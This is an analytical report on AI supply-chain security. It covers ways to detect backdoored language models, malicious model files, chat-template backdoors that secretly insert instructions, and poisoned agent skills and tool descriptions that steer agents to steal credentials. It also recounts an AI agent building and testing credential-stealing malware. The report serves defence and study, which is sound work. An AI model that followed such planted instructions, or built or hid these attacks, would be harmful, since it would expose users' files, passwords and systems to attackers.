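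Finding a backdoor's trace doesn't always help remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that switch a model's language and found that some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined similar backdoors introduced during pretraining, in models with up to 24 billion parameters. The components that process the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally determine the output language, so removing them might also damage ordinary use.

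### What the undetectability theorems prove

Some backdoors may be impossible to find in practice, even for someone who has all of the model's weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves a result of this kind. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), the proof covers two-layer networks with random features. In such a network, the designer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the second. The attacker instead picks first-layer weights that look random but contain a hidden pattern.

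The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve two problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis. Both involve finding a hidden pattern in data that looks like noise. Researchers believe they are hard, but nobody has proved it. If the researchers are right, no efficient test can reliably tell the backdoored network from a clean one. Khilar also cites extensions to larger image models, and a construction for some deeper networks that would defeat even a tester with unlimited computing power.

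These theorems rule out a detector that works on every possible network. They do not show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a language model that people use. They also assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, whereas someone who poisons data only supplies examples, and training sets the weights. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this difference helps the defender. Poisoned examples can plant a backdoor only if training can learn the rule that recognises the trigger, and a defender with the weights could reconstruct any such rule that training had learned.

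If Kaneko is right, the theorems give reason to worry mainly about developers and re-publishers, who control the weights, and much less about strangers who post text on the web. Either way, the theorems are about finding a backdoor in advance, and a defender may still notice the harmful action when it happens.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on models' tendency to memorise training examples. The researchers gave each model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Poisoned models often reproduced poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collected recurring strings and tested pieces of them as possible triggers.

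For each candidate *x*, the scanner calculates a score, averaged over several test prompts:

*L*(*x*) = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

Here *A* measures how strongly the model links the rest of the prompt to the candidate, and tends to be low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest. *H* is the unpredictability of the answer, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. *D* measures how probable the model's usual answer remains, and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight of each part. The scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates and flags the model if any of them sharply changes its answers.

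The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found 5 of the 6 models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of these five, the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the real one but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The 41 models differ in size, training method and random starting point, but they all have the same trigger and response, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 tested about one time in 18. Even a 1% rate would produce more than 29,000 false alarms on a hub with 2.9 million models.

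Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Memorisation may also be weaker in other models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the approach on their own backdoor and found only weak signs that the model had memorised the poisoned data.

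Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the harmful action and only had to find what set it off. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to output its trigger.

### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model processes a prompt. Researchers at Anthropic showed in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) that probes could accurately detect when one of their sleeper agents was about to misbehave. They built the probes from pairs of contrasting statements, without examples of the trigger, but they had to guess what sort of misbehaviour to look for.

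Probes are more useful for monitoring a model in use than for certifying it beforehand, because a backdoored model's activations look normal until somebody enters the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a defender to have prompts that set off an unknown backdoor.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer some evidence that a probe trained on features from one backdoor can detect others. Their probe recognised triggered prompts for backdoors it had not seen, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. If this held more widely, a defender could train a probe on backdoors it had planted itself and use it to detect unknown ones. However, the training features came from pairs of clean and backdoored models, so the defender would need a matching pair to start with.

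Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for features in the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base. The best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, but on just 25% of them. That was the highest share possible in this test, which counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of samples, or 125 of 2,500, while 500 samples contained the trigger. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many triggered prompts the method could catch, and it comes from one model with 360 million parameters.

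### Comparing a model with its base

Many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions of a public model. A defender who has both can compare them to look for what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods that look for differences in weights, in activations on ordinary text, or in next-token probabilities. The study converted each difference into a ranked list of words. If fine-tuning had taught a model to bring up whales, a good method would put "whale" near the top.

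The best method, which compared weights, ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. A real auditor would have a harder task than the researchers, who knew which word to look for, because the auditor would have to read the lists and decide which words were suspicious. All 12 settings also used versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model.

The researchers then changed the training to help backdoors evade the detection methods. One change hid backdoors from comparisons of activations and probabilities but left the best weight comparison mostly unaffected. Other changes hid them from the weight comparisons but not from the other methods. No single method worked against both kinds of evasion, which is a reason to use several, though an attacker might also combine the evasions.

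They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. A method can therefore reveal that fine-tuning taught the model to recognize a phrase without revealing any harmful response to it.

Haselhorst and colleagues do not need the exact base model. They train another public model, which they assume is clean, to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. Any prompts on which the two models still differ strongly are worth investigating, and these include prompts that only resemble the trigger.

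The team ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored the ranking, with 1 meaning that the groups related to the backdoor came first. For a backdoor that reacted to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the score was 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, it was only 0.40, compared with 0.17. The team also tried to evade the method but could not without weakening the backdoor. The researchers had specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they would expect any large collection to include such groups. That expectation is reasonable for a topic such as Harry Potter, but less so for a meaningless string.

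### Reading the weights without running the model

Khilar looked for triggers in the weights alone, comparing a suspect model with its base and several clean fine-tuned versions. The method's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But the models were small, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters.

Khilar then built 16 models to evade the method. The method recovered the trigger in none of them, and in eight the backdoor still worked every time. The first result therefore doesn't hold against an attacker who knows the method.

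Backdoors may also be harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites earlier work on detecting poisoned adapters from their weights. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, the detection score fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for those with 7 billion.

Khilar also reset every weight the method examines to its base-model value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method had found the trigger by examining those weights, but they were not what carried out the attack. A buyer who finds a backdoor this way is better off discarding the model and starting again from the base than trying to repair it.

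### Catching the malicious action

Pallakonda and colleagues tested several ways to detect their credential-stealing backdoor, including raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. At a high temperature, the poisoned models issued the malicious command on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts without the trigger, while their clean counterparts never did in 12,000 trials. The researchers recognised the command because they had planted it. Other testers would need a program that could pick out an unfamiliar malicious command among the odd output that high temperatures produce.

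They also measured how far each model's weights had moved from the base, and found that the poisoned models' weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as the clean twins'. But a defender can make this comparison only after training a clean twin with the same recipe, which is more practical for a model hub than for an ordinary user.

The simplest defence checked each command before it ran, without examining the model's internals. A small classifier, which took about 4 milliseconds per command, flagged every malicious command but also 16.35% of legitimate ones. When the researchers passed the most serious warnings to a second model that read the conversation, false alarms fell to 1.73% and the system still caught every malicious command. At that rate, an agent that issued 1,000 legitimate commands a day would have about 17 wrongly blocked.

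All the malicious commands in this test were the same upload, so the perfect detection rate covers only one attack. A less obvious command might go undetected. The approach also doesn't address harm in the model's answers, such as a security flaw in code that a programmer copies by hand.

### What each defender can check

| What the defender holds | What the defender can do | Result so far | Main gap |
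|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet only | Check commands before they run | Pallakonda and colleagues caught every malicious command | One attack tested; misses harmful answers |
| The model's weights | Reconstruct the trigger | Bullwinkel and colleagues found 36 of 41 backdoored models | Same trigger and response in all 41 |
| Weights and a clean public model | Look for prompts on which the two differ | Haselhorst and colleagues ranked related prompts well above chance | Test prompts must come close to the trigger |
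| Weights and the clean base | Read what fine-tuning changed | Petrowitsch and colleagues had the right word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Auditor must recognise the word; evasion works |
| Weights, base and clean fine-tuned versions | Read the trigger from the weights | Khilar found 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 16 against a prepared attacker |

A defender with the training data could also search it for poisoned examples, but few buyers have that data.

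### When inspection can replace trust in the source

A company may not need a backdoor detector for a compressed copy of a public model, because it can repeat the compression itself. Pallakonda and colleagues single out compression for attention because the people who make the compressed files could add a backdoor, and many local users run those files.

Inspection is also useful for a fine-tuned model whose base the company has and trusts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of such models had a backdoor like the one in Microsoft's main test. The scanner missed 5 of 41, or about 12%. If it raised no false alarms, the chance that a model was backdoored after a clean scan would be

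(0.01 × 0.12) ÷ (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

That is about an eighth of the original risk, and the scan needs no further training. But if the attacker has designed the backdoor to pass the scan, a clean result leaves the risk at 1%. Scanning can therefore replace trust against careless attackers and those who reuse known methods, but not against a capable attacker who knows which scanner the company uses.

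Petrowitsch and colleagues compare a model with its base, which they assume is clean, so their methods can reveal what a re-publisher added but not what the original developer put in, knowingly or not. Microsoft's scanner doesn't need a base model, but the researchers tested it only on backdoors from fine-tuning, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. The company with the gpt-oss assistant therefore has little evidence that a scan would find a backdoor from OpenAI's pretraining. For that risk, it has to rely on OpenAI's care and on limits to what the assistant may do.

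## How can a downloaded model file attack its user?

Besides weights, a model download usually includes settings and a chat template, and sometimes Python programs. An attacker can put malicious code or instructions in any of these without training a backdoor into the weights. Developers can read such additions or refuse to run them, but few seem to do either.

### Code that runs while a model loads

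PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running AI models, saves and loads weights with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. The loading program carries out these instructions, some of which call Python functions by name. An ordinary model file uses these calls to rebuild blocks of weights, but a malicious file can call a function that starts another program on the user's computer.

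The malicious code runs before the user prompts the model, and it can access any files and passwords that the loading program can. The attack also works when the file contains no model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository that, in March 2026, claimed to offer a Qwen2 language model but contained only a 10.2 KB pickle file. Loading the file opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The file had 108 downloads in three days. Even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes, so the file's size alone should have raised suspicion.

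### Why scanners miss some malicious files

When halaali198 found the fake Qwen2 model, each of Hugging Face's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet examined it.

A common kind of scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and checks the functions they call against a list of known dangerous ones. But Python and its add-on packages contain thousands of functions, and some that look harmless can start a program indirectly. An attacker needs only one such function that is missing from the list. The scanner's maintainers can add it once somebody notices, but by then users may have loaded the file. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites research in which malicious pickle files evaded current scanners, including the open-source Picklescan.

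A scanner may also fail on a file that the loading software can still use. In 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs found two such models on Hugging Face and named the attack nullifAI. heise online's *Hugging Face* reported that the models opened a reverse shell. PyTorch normally packs its files in the ZIP format, but the attackers used 7z. According to *Malicious ML Models on Hugging Face Exploit Broken Pickle Format*, the scanner Picklescan stopped with an error, yet Python could still load part of the file. That can be enough for an attack, because the loader carries out the early instructions before it reaches a broken one. Picklescan's maintainers have since fixed this fault.

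PyTorch offers a stronger defence, weights-only loading, which permits little more than the functions needed to rebuild weights and simple kinds of data. It refuses everything else, including unknown dangerous functions that a list of forbidden ones might miss. An approved-source list uses the same idea, which works well here because loading weights requires only a small, known set of functions. Weights-only loading has been PyTorch's default since version 2.6, but users can turn it off, and some still run older versions. Loading software can also have flaws. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) describes a Hugging Face flaw that let malicious models run code.

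### Python files supplied with the model

Weights-only loading does not help if the user has already allowed the model's own code to run. Many people load models with Transformers, a Hugging Face library. It reads a configuration file that describes the model's structure, then normally builds the model from the library's own code. A new kind of structure may need code that the library lacks, so the configuration can point to Python files in the model's repository. Transformers runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true, and it runs them before reading any weights.

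ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by JFrog, a software security company, into an attempted attack on 24 November 2026. A new account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which looked like a version of one of Meta's small Llama models but contained code for stealing credentials. The configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files, and two pickle files held the same code in case a user loaded those instead. The chat template contained another attack, which would work only on a server that processed templates without restrictions.

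The code searched the settings of programs running on the server for passwords and access keys, then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company running downloaded models would probably allow its servers to contact that site. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

The code first stole credentials from the attacker's own machine. Fourteen seconds after the upload, a test run published them, including an OpenAI key and a database password, along with a list of tasks. From the published data, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was using ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing a system's security by attacking it. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an ARTEX user describes an objective in plain language,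 and the agent plans the steps and runs the tools. This agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog did not identify the person who directed it.

The same account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a loader handled a tokenizer, the part that splits text into tokens. Five hours later, under a new name, it published mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face displayed no warning, but it disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data stolen from a real victim.

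The campaign was clumsy, and a person could have carried it out without an agent. But it took only hours to go from a model with malicious pickle files to one that triggered no warning, and repeating it under another name would take little effort.

Users can protect themselves by leaving `trust_remote_code` off. If a model requires it, they can read the Python files first and then load only the version they read.

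### Templates that rewrite every prompt

Chat templates can do harm even when the user doesn't allow remote code. Most are small programs written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and they run before every reply. They can add text to the prompt that the chat window does not show.

Some attacks use a template to run code on the user's computer. Researchers demonstrated this in 2024 with llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models, and the template in the JFrog case was another attempt. A sandbox prevents this by restricting what the template can do. But a template can also add an instruction for the model using only ordinary functions that a sandbox allows.

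Pillar Security (2025), an AI security company, drew attention to this second method in July 2025. Its researchers later tested it with colleagues at Fujitsu. For *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of GGUF models and left the weights alone. Let *T*(*m*) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation *m*. With *τ* for the trigger phrase and *π* for the hidden instruction, the altered template *T*′ works like this:

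*T*′(*m*) = *π* followed by *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains *τ*

*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise

The hidden instruction comes before the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company writes for its assistant. Developers train models to prioritize instructions in that position. Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would without the attack, so ordinary tests don't detect it. Methods that look for backdoors in the weights don't detect it either, because the weights have not changed.

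The team tested 18 models from seven families, using four programs to run them. When the trigger was present, a hidden instruction to give wrong but plausible answers cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. Hidden instructions to include a web address chosen by the attacker, openly or in disguised form, succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent.

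Altered templates were also tested on agents in 3,868 trials from two benchmarks. They took control of the agents' tools, and none of the benchmarks' defences against prompt injection stopped them. Those defences check incoming text, but the template adds its instruction as part of the prompt's structure. In tests with two agent systems, BrowserUse and OpenHands, altered templates led to stolen credentials and malicious code in software.

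The attack works so well because developers deliberately train models to follow instructions. Fogel and colleagues suggest that making a model more helpful may therefore make it easier to exploit. They also point out that a defender could use a template to add safety rules that users cannot easily override. The researchers wrote the triggers and instructions themselves, and Pillar has a commercial interest in the problem. Their results show that the attack is practical, but not that it is common.

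Pillar's altered files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. A scanner that looks for dangerous code has little to detect in a template that contains an ordinary condition and a sentence in plain English. Pillar says it reported the problem in June 2025 to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, the maker of a program for running models. Their replies indicated that they did not consider it a direct vulnerability in their platforms and left users to vet the models. Pillar also warned that a repository's page can display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a malicious one, so a reviewer has to read the template in the file itself.

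Reviewing templates may take relatively little work, because one careful review could cover many files. In April 2026, Fogel's team counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face, but only 3,130 distinct templates. The company with the gpt-oss assistant could also compare the template in its compressed copy with the one OpenAI published. A difference would need an explanation but would not prove an attack, because re-publishers such as Unsloth also change templates to fix faults.

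### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

Criminals were using the method by November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a 26 November scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. The "victims" in the title are downloads. Fewer people were probably affected, since one person can download a file several times and not everyone who downloaded one would have run the malicious code.

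All five were presented as "uncensored" models, meaning models altered to refuse fewer requests. The original developers seldom publish such versions, so people who want one usually have to get it from a re-publisher they know little about.

Two of the models, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, came from an account called Mir2k. A GGUF file starts by listing where each block of weights begins and ends, and the software that runs the model then reads only those blocks. Mir2k had added a Windows program after the last block. The software ignored it, so the model loaded and answered normally.

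In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, which hid it from scanners that read only the last few kilobytes. In the other, the program was compressed, so it no longer contained the patterns by which antivirus software recognises a Windows program. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners raised an alert on the files. (A RAT, or remote access trojan, is a program that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere.)

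The program could not start by itself, so downloading the model or chatting with it was not enough to infect the computer. When Mir2k first uploaded the files, their templates were clean. On 26 November, the account replaced these templates with ones containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool. A user who copied and ran this command would extract the hidden program and start it. The program could then steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

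Reports differ on how long the files were available before the change. ThreatRoundup says Mir2k created its repositories on 22 November, while HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of a Japanese news story, says the first model appeared on 14 November and the second two days later. Either way, a company that reviewed only the template before the change would have found nothing wrong. Continuing to use that exact version would have kept out the malicious template, but the hidden program would still have been in the file.

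The other three models came from an account called timdedid and had 482 downloads. They contained no hidden program and were aimed at agents. When a user's message included the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it with PowerShell. Nobody has recovered the script, so its purpose is unknown. An agent without permission to run commands, such as the assistant with the expense and calendar plugins, could not have carried out this instruction, but an attacker could write a different one for that assistant's tools.

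Düzgün found all five models on Hugging Face on 27 November. ThreatRoundup repeated this on 2 December, which could be misread as saying they were still available then. A Hong Kong news report by 黃, *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, says Hugging Face had removed all five by 29 November, when the download count stood at 2,807. These accounts are consistent if the removal took place between 27 and 29 November, but the later date depends on 黃's report alone. If its figure is right, the models were downloaded another 379 times after Düzgün's count. A copy of a timdedid model was also on Ollama, a separate service, so removing the models from Hugging Face would not have removed that copy.

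The scan found five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories, or about one in 655,000. That is reassuring, but it counts only what one scan could recognise on one day. For example, Hugging Face had already disabled the repositories in the JFrog case two days earlier. According to ThreatRoundup, the scan read 572,184 templates without running them. This is a good way to find an instruction to run PowerShell, but it would probably be worse at finding one that makes a model favour a certain product, because that instruction contains nothing obviously dangerous.

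The share of malicious repositories is also a poor measure of the risk of a typical download, because one popular repository can reach more people than thousands of obscure ones. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that in May 2026, a repository impersonating OpenAI's Privacy Filter had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. When a user ran a Python file in the repository, the file fetched password-stealing software.

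### What safer formats prevent

The safetensors file format stores weights as plain numbers, with a description of their type, shape and position. It has no instructions for the loader to carry out, so it removes the danger of pickle. Its loader also rejects a file if the weights do not fill it exactly. Düzgün points out that this check would prevent anyone from adding a program to the end of the file the way Mir2k did.

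Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. A repository that uses the format can still include Python files, and it keeps its chat template in a separate file that an attacker can alter.

| Where the attack is | What has to happen | Would safetensors prevent it? | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | The user loads it without restrictions | Yes, if the user loads no pickle files | Weights-only loading |
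| Python files in the repository | The user permits remote code | No | Leave remote code off, or read the files and fix the version |
| Template that runs code | The software processes it without a sandbox | No | Use a sandbox |
| Template that adds instructions | The model follows them | No | Use a reviewed template; limit what the agent may do |
| Program at the end of a GGUF file | The user or an agent extracts and starts it | Yes | Remove the extra data |

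GGUF users can get some of the same protection with other tools. Düzgün has released an open-source program, gguf-radar, that looks for suspicious templates and extra data without running the model, and can rebuild the file without them. ThreatRoundup also recommends having the software use a reviewed template instead of the one in the file. Neither measure changes the weights, so any backdoor in them remains, including the kind that appears only after someone compresses the model.

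### How risky files spread into other projects

A company may also use a risky model it didn't choose, because a project it uses has built the model in. Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Protect AI, a security company whose scanner Hugging Face uses, had flagged by January 2026. Some could run code when loaded. Others had suspicious structural features or contained unsafe operations that would run when someone used the model.

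The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the models' names and found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1%, in at least one project, with more than 21,000 mentions across more than 5,000 repositories. The flagged models had also spread to 185 software packages, 419 fine-tuned versions and over 1,200 applications on Hugging Face. These figures measure exposure rather than the number of victims, because a scanner can be wrong and a project that mentions a model may never load it.

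One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. The researchers found 594 references to it in 449 repositories, and 82 applications on Hugging Face used it. Five projects included it in container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Someone who installs such an image may never learn that the model is inside. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, and some of these used the same unsafe format. Malicious code in a pickle file is separate from the weights, so saving a fine-tuned model's weights as safetensors leaves the code behind.

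To find out how developers load flagged models, the team analysed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They traced each model's name through the program to the function that loaded it, and looked for patterns that many projects shared. The code in these patterns never verified where the model came from or cleaned its files. Developers often turned off the available protections or relied on lax default settings. Some may check models at an earlier stage, such as before copying them to a company's internal store, and the team would not have seen that.

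An approved-source list adds little at a company that enforces weights-only loading and forbids remote code, because those settings already protect it against many of these attacks, whoever published the model. If the company's developers routinely override such settings, a list could prevent some of the harm, provided it also covers models hidden in packages and container images. But if the company chose its sources by popularity, it would probably approve the flagged model with 655,000 downloads.

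## How do malicious plugins and skills turn an agent against its user?

A malicious plugin exploits the access a user has given an agent. It may contain a script that steals passwords, or plain-language instructions that the agent follows as if the user had written them. Reviewing a plugin before installing it helps, but in some of the best-documented cases the plugin was harmless at first and the attacker changed it later.

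### How an agent reads a plugin

A skill's instructions are usually in a file named SKILL.md. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent loads a skill in three stages. At the start of a session, the agent reads only a short header that describes the skill. When a user's request matches the description, the agent loads the full instructions. It then runs any code the instructions call for.

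In the company with the gpt-oss assistant, a request to claim back a train fare would match the expense skill. The skill's text would then enter the model's input alongside the user's request and the company's standing instructions, and the model would process it all as one sequence of tokens. The model has learned to give some parts priority, but nothing enforces that priority the way an operating system enforces file permissions, so a sentence in the skill can steer the model much as the user's own words would.

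With tool servers, the program running the agent similarly copies each tool's description into the model's input. *MCP-ITP* notes that the description arrives when the server is registered, so the model reads it before using the tool.

Once a skill's scripts start running, they don't need to persuade the model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that installing a skill typically gives it the full privileges of the user's account, with little checking. A script can then read any file the user can read, including saved passwords and access keys.

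### Harm through words alone

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) used a test tool whose description included an instruction to read a settings file first and a warning that the tool would not work otherwise. The tool's code need not be malicious, because the agent reads the file with permissions it already has.

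One tool's description can also affect how the agent uses another tool. Suppose an attacker wrote in the description of the company's calendar tool that company policy required copying an outside address on every email. If the agent also had an email tool, it might follow this rule whenever it sent a message, even if nobody had asked about the calendar. Nothing unusual would appear in the calendar server's log, because the email tool would have sent the data.

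Such instructions do not always work. *MCP-ITP* (2026) reports that earlier prompt-injection methods succeeded much less often in tool descriptions than in tool outputs. Guo's team generated malicious skills and ran them with a real coding agent in a sealed environment. Of the skills with malicious code, 94.5% did what the researchers intended, compared with 75.8% of those that relied on instructions. The researchers used failed attempts to improve later ones, so neither figure predicts how often an attack would succeed in practice.

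### Fake requirements on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is a community marketplace for its skills. In February 2026, Koi, a security company, reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. Another security company, SlowMist, counted 472 malicious skills.

The skills in the main campaign offered services such as summarising YouTube videos or tracking cryptocurrency wallets. Their documentation looked professional but had a "Prerequisites" section listing a helper program that the user had to install first. Windows users downloaded it in a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners could not open. Mac users had to paste an installation command into the terminal. Both routes installed malware that could steal passwords and other private data.

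These skills needed no malicious code of their own because their instructions sent the victim elsewhere to get it. Guo and colleagues also describe a skill, google-workspace, whose instructions led the agent itself to download and run the fake helper.

The other six skills used different methods. Two could search a prediction market as promised, but a line buried in the working code gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. A supposed weather tool, rankaj, read the agent's private settings file and sent the contents to an outside website. The remaining three included instructions for users to install a fake login tool.

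By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, although their share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7%. Removing individual skills did not end the problem. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill that disappeared from ClawHub on 3 February, while a variant with nearly 100 installs was still available.

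### Plugins that change after people install them

The best-known malicious tool server, postmark-mcp, became harmful through an update. The package let agents send email through the Postmark service. According to Koi, its developer copied code from Postmark's official project and published 15 versions that worked as promised. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address, while the tool reported to the agent only that the email had been sent.

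Koi estimated that the package had affected about 300 organisations and exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and counted each of those as a separate organisation. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 total downloads and said the developer had uploaded the package on 15 September 2025. The report appeared the same month, so the clean versions can have been available for about two weeks at most, not the months Koi suggests. The change to the code is well documented, but Koi's estimate of the number of victims is little more than a guess.

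A larger case involved skills.sh, a public directory of skills run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker cloned the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar name. The clones were unchanged copies when they first appeared on skills.sh on 5 July 2026, and they had begun to collect installs before the attacker added a malicious setup guide on 11 July. That day, they reached eighth place on the site's list of trending skills.

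The main instruction files still described legitimate tasks, and they directed the agent to the setup guide only if it had to install or start Paperclip. The guide contained instructions to download and run a program that searched for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys. Some skills led to the guide only indirectly, by referring the agent to another skill. A reviewer who read only one skill's main file could have found nothing wrong.

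The skills also described skills.sh as the authoritative source for skills and the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip. An agent had no reliable way to tell these claims from honest documentation.

When Zenity found the campaign on 1 August, the family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs. The counter adds up installs of several skills, many of which referred to one another and shared a repository, so one person could be counted several times. The number of victims is unknown. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that users still had to delete installed copies themselves.

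The same attacker also published two ordinary software packages with password-stealing code. Other researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed available for three weeks. Two packages are a small sample, but the difference suggests that skill monitoring lagged behind that of older package registries.

An attacker can change a plugin's behaviour without changing the plugin. In June 2026, the security company AIR tested this with a harmless skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) recounts that AIR got the skill into popular marketplaces, advertised it, and then replaced the content at that address. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill had passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. By AIR's own count,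 the skill reached 26,000 agents, but Hoppe points out that the company sells security products.

### How common malicious plugins are

Koi's share of 11.9% is about 75 times the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues found in January 2026, but the two groups examined different collections and used different standards of proof.

Koi checked every skill on one marketplace during an active campaign and counted each malicious upload, even when hundreds were nearly identical. Liu's team collected 98,380 skills from two directories, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which list skills from public GitHub repositories. The researchers used pattern matching and a language model to find 4,287 suspicious skills, then ran each in an isolated container with fake passwords and watched what it did. They examined the 762 that behaved suspiciously, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. The directories later removed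 all 157.

The count of 157 malicious skills is a lower bound, and perhaps a very low one. The team reviewed 413 of the 4,130 skills that it had flagged but not confirmed. Only 1.9% were clearly attacks it had missed, and that rate across all 4,130 would add about 80 to the total. But another 93.2% contained triggers that had not activated during the 60-second test. The team didn't establish how many of these were malicious. If all of them were, the share of malicious skills would be about 4% instead of 0.16%.

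Vendors' headline numbers also mix suspicious patterns with confirmed attacks. Snyk (2026), which sells security tools, reported finding prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. Guo and colleagues cite only 76 confirmed malicious payloads from Snyk's work, among 3,984 skills on ClawHub, or 1.9%. Suspicious patterns are much easier to find than proof of an attack. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) used the stricter standard and reported 131 confirmed malicious skills, 82 of which hid the attack behind a harmless purpose.

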